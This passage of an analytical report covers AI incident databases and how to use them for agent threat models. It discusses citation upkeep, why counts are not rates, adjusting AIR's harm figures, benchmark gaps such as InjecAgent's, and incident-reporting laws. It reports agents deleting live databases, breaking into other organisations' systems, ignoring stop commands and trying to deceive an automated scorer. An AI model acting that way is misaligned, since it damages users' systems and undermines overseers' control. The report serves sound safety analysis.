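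Dead links are easier to deal with, at least for text, because the AI Incident Database stores the full text of its reports. Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to preserve the source's wording when they convert a page. If Grigorev deleted his post, readers could still find his words under report 7027.

His screenshots are less secure because the stored report links to images on the servers of Substack, which hosts his newsletter. They include the terminal's list of destroyed resources and AWS's email confirming the recovery. If Substack removed them, readers would lose some of the best support for his account. An analyst who relies on an image should save a copy with the date and original address, though copyright may prevent the team from publishing it.

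### One event under several codes

The same event often has a code in more than one database, and some cases also have a code for the underlying flaw:

| Case | Codes |
|---|---|
| Replit deletion | AI Incident Database incident 1152; AIR-2025-0061; an OECD entry dated 19 July 2025 |
| DataTalks.Club deletion | AI Incident Database incident 1424; an OECD entry dated 7 March 2026 |
| EchoLeak | AIR-2025-0039 for the disclosure; CVE-2025-32711 for the flaw |

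A threat entry should treat each row as one case. The analyst can choose one code as the main reference, preferably from the record that leads most directly to the primary report, and list the others after "also recorded as". A reader who has the code AIR-2025-0061 will then see that the entry already covers that case. The "In other databases" field in the OECD's entries may help the analyst match records.

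Keeping the extra codes also protects the citation. If the OECD changed its codes, incident 1424 would still lead to the DataTalks.Club case.

When a database merges two records, the analyst should cite the surviving code and keep the old one as an alias, since earlier test reports may use it. If an entry counted the two codes as separate cases, its case count falls by one. If a database splits a record, the analyst has to reread the sources and decide which of the new records supports the claim. If it removes a record, the analyst should find out why before deleting the citation, because the reason may affect other entries too.

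### A schedule for rechecking

Checking everything constantly would take too long. A catalogue of 40 entries with three citations each has 120 citations, and at five minutes apiece a full check takes ten hours. It makes sense to spend most of that time on cases that could change the team's decisions:

| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Every month, by software | Whether each link still opens |
| Every three months | Disputed cases, and those that depend on anonymous or secondary sources |
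| Every year | All other citations |
| Before relying on an entry to approve a release | Every citation in that entry |
| When OWASP or MITRE issues a new version | The catalogue codes, but not the record identifiers |
| As soon as the team learns of it | A court ruling, company investigation or database correction that affects a cited case |

The monthly check takes little effort, but it can miss changes because a page can open normally after someone has rewritten it. For the other checks, a person should compare the current page with the saved copy and record the date, any change, and how it affects the entry.

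Suppose Amazon published an investigation showing that an engineer, not Kiro, had deleted the AWS environment. The analyst would keep incident 1442 in the log, note the new finding, and remove the case from the entry's evidence. The threat statement could stay the same because the two remaining cases, the Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions, both support it, and the team would not need to change the safeguard.

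## What incident records can and cannot show about likelihood and coverage

The number of cases in an entry shows how many failures became public. Removing the Kiro case would reduce the coding-agent entry from three cases to two, but it would not change how likely a coding agent is to delete a live database. To estimate that likelihood, an analyst would also need to know how often coding agents had worked on live systems, including all the times nothing went wrong.

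### Why a count is not a rate

A rate needs two numbers:

failure rate = failures / tasks attempted

Public incident databases include only some of agents' failures and almost never include the number of tasks the agents performed, so they rarely show how often agents fail. Suppose a database lists 30 mistaken payments by one company's agent and three by another's. If the first agent made ten million payments and the second made 100,000, the first has three recorded mistakes per million payments and the second has 30, even though the first has ten times as many records.

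That calculation assumes that every mistake became public. If journalists reported one in ten of the first agent's mistakes, because it is famous, and one in 100 of the second's, the second agent's true failure rate would be 100 times the first's.

Even a heavily scrutinised company may have many failures that outsiders don't know about. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's response that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major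 AI company has identified. The meaning of the alleged figure depends on what counts as losing control, and an analyst would need the number of test runs to turn it into a rate.

Anthropic's review of its own tests is a rare public example with both the number of incidents and the number of test runs. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate applies only to Anthropic's mix of tests, so it would be wrong to use it for a deployed payments agent.

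Some other industries can estimate how many incidents their records miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. With 910 reports, an analyst could infer about 1,000 collisions and divide by the number of flights to estimate the collision rate. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI agents. Aviation's voluntary reports have the same weakness as AI incident records. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system and, as Kumar and colleagues note, states that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

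### What AIR's harm figures measure

Of AIR's 487 records, 184 involve realised harm, or 38%. The share differs enormously depending on how a case became public:

| Disclosure class | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| No-adversary failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Reported by a vulnerability finder | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Shown in research | 86 | 3 | 3% |
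| **All records** | **487** | **184** | **38%** |

These differences are unsurprising. People who report a flaw privately want it fixed before it harms anyone, whereas a failure without an attacker usually becomes public because somebody lost something.

The 38% therefore mainly reflects the mix of cases in AIR. If researchers published another 100 demonstrations that harmed nobody, the share would fall to 31% (184 of 587), although agents would be no safer.

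Comparing the roles that AI systems played can mislead in the same way. Realised harm appears in 31 of the 36 records (86%) in which a person acted on an AI system's output, but in only 124 of the 380 (33%) in which the agent itself acted. Differences in reporting are a likelier explanation for this gap than agents being safer when they act alone. Bad advice probably attracts little attention until somebody follows it and suffers, whereas researchers publish many harmless demonstrations of agents acting.

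The 33% also depends on how the 113 records in which it is debatable whether the agent acted are classified. The share falls to 27% if all of them are classified in the direction that lowers it, and rises to 42% if all are classified the other way.

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved realised harm. The ordinary 95% interval is 20% to 29%, but it is calculated as if the records were unrelated. Kumar and colleagues also repeatedly resampled the data while keeping all records from the same website together, which widened the interval to 15% to 38%. Even the wider interval covers only uncertainty within AIR's sample and does not account for incidents that never became public.

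Changes over time are also hard to interpret, including the reported rise in scheming-related incidents on X. AIR's mix of disclosure classes varies from year to year, and its 2026 data stop on 5 September.

### Whether harm rises with autonomy

AIR's figures seem to show that autonomy is dangerous. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. But the way the cases became public changes at almost the same rate:

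| | Assistants | Approval-gated copilots | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Realised harm | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 40 (24%) | 32 (54%) |
| Seen in the wild, or no-adversary failure | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 52 (31%) | 33 (56%) |

Most of AIR's records about assistants describe security research, which rarely involves a victim. More than half of its records about fully autonomous agents describe real attacks and accidents, which usually involve one.

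One way to adjust for this is to ask what each group's share would be if all four had the same mix of disclosure classes. The calculation, called direct standardisation, is:

adjusted share = Σ w꜀ × h꜀

Here w꜀ is the proportion of all the records that belong to disclosure class c, and h꜀ is the proportion of the group's own records in that class that involved harm. The 336 records comprise 56 cases seen in the wild, 38 no-adversary failures, 164 reports from vulnerability finders and 78 research demonstrations. For assistants, this gives:

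(56/336 × 2/3) + (38/336 × 4/4) + (164/336 × 1/57) + (78/336 × 0/19) ≈ 23%

Kumar and colleagues published the counts for this calculation but reported only the results of a different one, which covers the full catalogue of 487 records. The table shows both:

| Share with realised harm | Assistants | Approval-gated copilots | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 records, unadjusted | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
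| 336 records, adjusted (calculated here from AIR's counts) | 23% | 28% | 22% | 32% |
| 487 records, adjusted by Kumar and colleagues | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

The first and last rows describe different populations, so the difference between 54% and 45% for fully autonomous agents does not measure the effect of adjustment. The full catalogue includes physical systems without generative AI, and cases in which the AI system was the target or a person acted on its output. Real attacks and no-adversary failures make up 41% of the full catalogue, compared with 28% of the 336 records, and this larger share raises all four figures in the last row.

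The first two rows are comparable because they use the same records. The steep rise largely disappears after adjustment, so most of it comes from differences in how the cases became public.

The remaining differences depend on very few records. AIR has three in-the-wild cases involving assistants, and changing the outcome of one would move the adjusted figure for assistants by almost six percentage points. The figure for approval-gated copilots relies on two cases that did not come from research or vulnerability reports. For fully autonomous agents, two unusual cases in which research or vulnerability reporting harmed someone raise the figure from 26% to 32%.

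None of this shows that autonomy is harmless. If fully autonomous agents do cause more accidents, the extra accidents would enter AIR as no-adversary failures, almost all with realised harm. Giving every group the same proportion of no-adversary failures would then remove the effect the analyst was looking for. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the adjustment to measure cause and effect.

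Wang and colleagues found that most of the high-autonomy incidents in their 2016–2026 collection fall in the later years, so comparing low-autonomy and high-autonomy incidents also partly means comparing older and newer technology.

A company can get a better answer from an experiment. It could give a payments agent the same 500 invoices twice, once with a person approving each payment and once without, and compare the losses. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which the model and task stay the same and only the configuration changes.

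### How a few publishers change the result

AIR depends on a few publishers, so excluding one can easily change its headline figure, the share of records with realised harm. Removing the site Embrace the Red raises that share from 24% (81 of 336 records) to 31% (81 of 261), because none of the site's 75 records involved realised harm.

Removing the ten largest sources takes out 170 records, only 14 of which involved realised harm. Of the remaining 166 records, 67 (40%) involved realised harm, compared with 24% of the full set. The 40% isn't a corrected version of the 24%, because leaving out productive researchers creates a different bias.

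Keeping only the high-confidence records lowers the share involving realised harm to 22%, because half of the 22 records that drop out involved such harm. Accounts of losses may be more likely to come only from the press, which AIR rates lower than an original source. An analyst who removes the weaker records to make the data more reliable also removes a disproportionate number of harmful cases.

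A practitioner can run the same check on any collection by removing the largest source and seeing whether the conclusion still holds.

### What can guide priorities instead

Incident records can still help a team decide what to address first. A single well-documented case proves that a path to harm exists. This matters especially for attacks, because a criminal can read a published demonstration and copy it. One accident shows what can happen under certain conditions, and the team has to find out how often its own agent meets them.

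Repeated incidents strengthen the evidence when they are independent. Live databases were lost at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS with three different products in use, so a quirk of one product is an unlikely explanation. But the cases are not fully independent. DataTalks.Club was using Claude Code and, according to the incident title that Wang and colleagues cite, the Cursor agent at PocketOS was running Claude Opus 4.6. A weakness shared by Claude models could have contributed to both losses. The cases still justify testing any coding agent, but they are weaker evidence that models from every developer have the problem.

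A failure that seems rare can still deserve attention if it is severe. Record counts don't measure severity, since AIR gives one record each to a campaign with hundreds of victims and a demonstration with no victims. A team can instead compare the worst documented outcomes and check whether its own agent has the access needed to cause them.

To estimate frequency, the team needs data on exposure, meaning how often its agent faces the relevant situation. Its own logs are usually the best source. For an accident, the estimate is:

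expected failures = number of opportunities × failure rate in tests

Suppose a payments agent handles 600 invoices a year that arrive in an unfamiliar format. In tests, it pays the wrong amount on two of 200 such invoices, or 1%, so the company should expect about six such mistakes a year. With so few test failures, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to 21, but even that range is more useful than a count of other companies' incidents.

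This calculation is less suitable for attacks, because attackers choose how often to try. If hidden instructions redirect a payment in only 1% of tests, an attacker who sends 500 such invoices still has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming each attempt is independent:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The company should therefore put more weight on whether the attack works at all and how much money the agent could send.

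Company records have gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that counts only automatic alerts could miss many failures, so it should include complaints from customers, suppliers and staff.

### Failures that security tests leave out

Incident records can also show what a set of tests misses. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with InjecAgent, whose 1,054 tests each hide an attacker's instruction in material that a tool returns to the agent, so none covers failures like those in the 92 AIR records that involve no adversary.

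The number 1,054 makes InjecAgent look broader than it is. Its designers combined 17 tools with 62 attacks, and 17 × 62 = 1,054. Kumar and colleagues compared the tools with AIR's twelve attack surfaces and found that they resembled only three:

| Attack surface | Tests |
|---|---|
| Enterprise assistants | 434 |
| Browser agents | 434 |
| Coding agents | 186 |
| The other nine | 0 |

AIR's published totals imply that only 38 of the 92 no-adversary failures involve a generative AI system that acted. Another 44 involve systems without generative AI, almost all of them physical machines, and in the remaining ten the AI system did not itself act. For a team testing a software agent, the 38 are the most relevant evidence of a gap. The gap is still important because 34 of those cases involve realised harm.

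InjecAgent's narrow scope is reasonable because it is meant to test for indirect prompt injection, but a good score doesn't show that an agent is safe in general. Some other well-known tests leave similar gaps. AgentDojo has 629 security cases and checks what the agent actually changed, but those cases also depend on an attacker. AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses harmful requests, so it doesn't cover an agent that causes damage while carrying out a harmless one.

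To cover no-adversary failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the conditions for recovery. A team could apply this to a payments agent as follows:

| What to vary | Test | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Send 500 invoices in an hour | Whether the agent skips its usual checks |
| State | Leave a supplier's old account number in the agent's records | Whether it pays the old account |
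| Permissions | Let it edit supplier details when it only needs to make payments | Whether it changes them to get a payment through |
| Recovery | Cut the bank connection just after it sends a payment | Whether it pays again |

The team can then label its tests with the same triggers and attack surfaces as its incident records and look for combinations in the records that it hasn't tested. The number of records shouldn't determine the number of tests. If AIR has 20 records of one failure and two of another, both failures still need testing.

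### Threats with no recorded case

The comparison should also run in the other direction, because some serious threats have no recorded incidents. When a database has no cases of a failure, it can mean that the failure has not happened, or that nobody noticed it, published it or accepted it into the database.

The absence of a failure from a public database puts no upper limit on how likely that failure is, but a company can estimate a limit from its own logs even if they show no failures. For example, if an agent has made 30,000 payments without sending money to the wrong account, the failure rate is probably below about one in 10,000. This estimate uses the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of trials to get an approximate 95% upper limit. The limit is valid only if staff would have noticed a wrong payment, and it may no longer apply once the company changes the model or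 its permissions.

For threats without cases, a team has to look for other kinds of evidence:

| Threat | What the public record contains | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts for parties whose interests conflict | No case among Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents | Tests in which one party gains from a choice that costs the other |
| An agent successfully hides its actions from monitoring | No agent in METR's 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs | Exercises in which testers plant misconduct and see whether the monitor finds it |
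| Operators can no longer stop an agent or contain what it does | Smaller failures, such as ignored stop commands | Separate tests of shutting the agent down, cancelling its credentials and restoring its changes |
| An agent's cyberattack disrupts a hospital or power grid | Break-ins at other organisations; California's lawsuit raises attacks on such systems as a potential concern | Authorised tests on copies of the systems, and engineers' analysis of what an intruder could reach |

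Wang and colleagues consider agents that serve conflicting interests the case most likely to require a failure mode beyond the twelve on their list. Such conflicts are easy to imagine in ordinary business. For example, a company's payments agent might come from a bank that earns a fee whenever the agent chooses a faster transfer.

The company could test for this by giving its agent 100 payments with no urgent deadline, then repeating the test after removing any mention of the bank's fee from the agent's instructions. If the agent chooses the faster transfer 40 times when the instructions mention the fee and five times when they don't, the fee is probably influencing its choice. The company would then have demonstrated the problem in its own system without waiting for another company to report a loss.

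A catalogue that accepts threats without recorded cases could fill up with speculation, because anyone can invent a threat. The rules for extending a threat entry can limit this if each entry must also include at least one step that the team can test. "The agent betrays the company" would fail this requirement, while "the agent chooses a more expensive transfer because its provider earns a fee" would pass.

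Waiting for a first incident before including a threat is also risky. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites normal accident theory, which implies that severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems. If that applies to AI, some future failures will have no close precedent. The theory can't be used to predict which ones, so it is a reason to set aside some time for unrecorded threats, but not to add any particular one to the threat model.

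### What mandatory reporting could add

Laws that require companies to report incidents could make the record less dependent on publicity, because a developer would have to report certain events even if no journalist had noticed them. The three laws below cover only the most serious events:

| Law | What triggers a report | When it applies | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | The rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Unclear, as companies report to authorities |
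| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain dangerous deception of the developer | Already in force | Anonymised totals, with the first annual report due on 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as California's | 1 January 2027 | Unclear |

Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU reporting deadline depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Companies will report to national authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

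The EU amended its timetable in a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. The December 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The August 2028 date applies to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The duty to report incidents concerns high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before those dates. An agent that screens job applicants is more likely to fall within these rules than one that pays suppliers.

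Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments will also make the EU's AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and that the office will receive serious-incident reports itself. This could help with agents, because one office could compare similar failures from several countries.

California's law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incidents must involve actual harm, with one exception. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A catastrophic risk is one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to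 the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

These thresholds exclude most of the cases useful for threat models. The Replit deletion and the EchoLeak demonstration injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold either. The harm triggers don't fit, because no deaths or injuries were reported. The deception trigger is more arguable, since the agents tried to fool OpenAI's automated scorer, but the state would also have needed to find a material increase in catastrophic risk.

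The same definition helps explain how a company could lose control of its agents many times without having to report it. Under SB 53, a company must report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The figure of 80 incidents at OpenAI became public through the state's lawsuit.

OpenAI had itself called for a stronger law before the state sued. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description would fit the Hugging Face attack. Monitoring would also help where a reporting deadline cannot, because developers can't report an incident they haven't noticed. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion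 days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

New York's final RAISE Act adopts California's definition instead of the threshold originally planned, which was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a similar framework in Illinois. A shared definition will make reports from different states easier to compare, but every state's reports will have the same gaps.

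Researchers will not be able to read California's individual incident reports, because the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts them from public-records requests. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised, aggregated information each year. The first of these annual reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

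An anonymised total cannot support a threat entry, because it doesn't show what the agent did or what access it had. It could help measure coverage. If California reports 12 incidents and a thorough search finds only three public cases from the same period that seem to qualify, the public record includes at most about a quarter of the reported incidents. Adding the three to the 12 could count incidents twice, since the state's total may already include some or all of the public cases.

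The total still won't give an incident rate unless developers also report how much people use their models. An increase in reports also won't necessarily mean more failures. Kumar and colleagues point to a public database of data breaches whose maintainers warn that legal requirements skew its contents. If reports from New York first appear in 2027, the new law will be the obvious explanation.

Near misses will probably need a separate channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* observes that few reporting systems both help people learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. If a payments agent tried to send £40,000 to a stranger and failed only because of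 a spending limit, none of the three laws would require the company to report it, but a similar programme for AI could accept a confidential report from an engineer.
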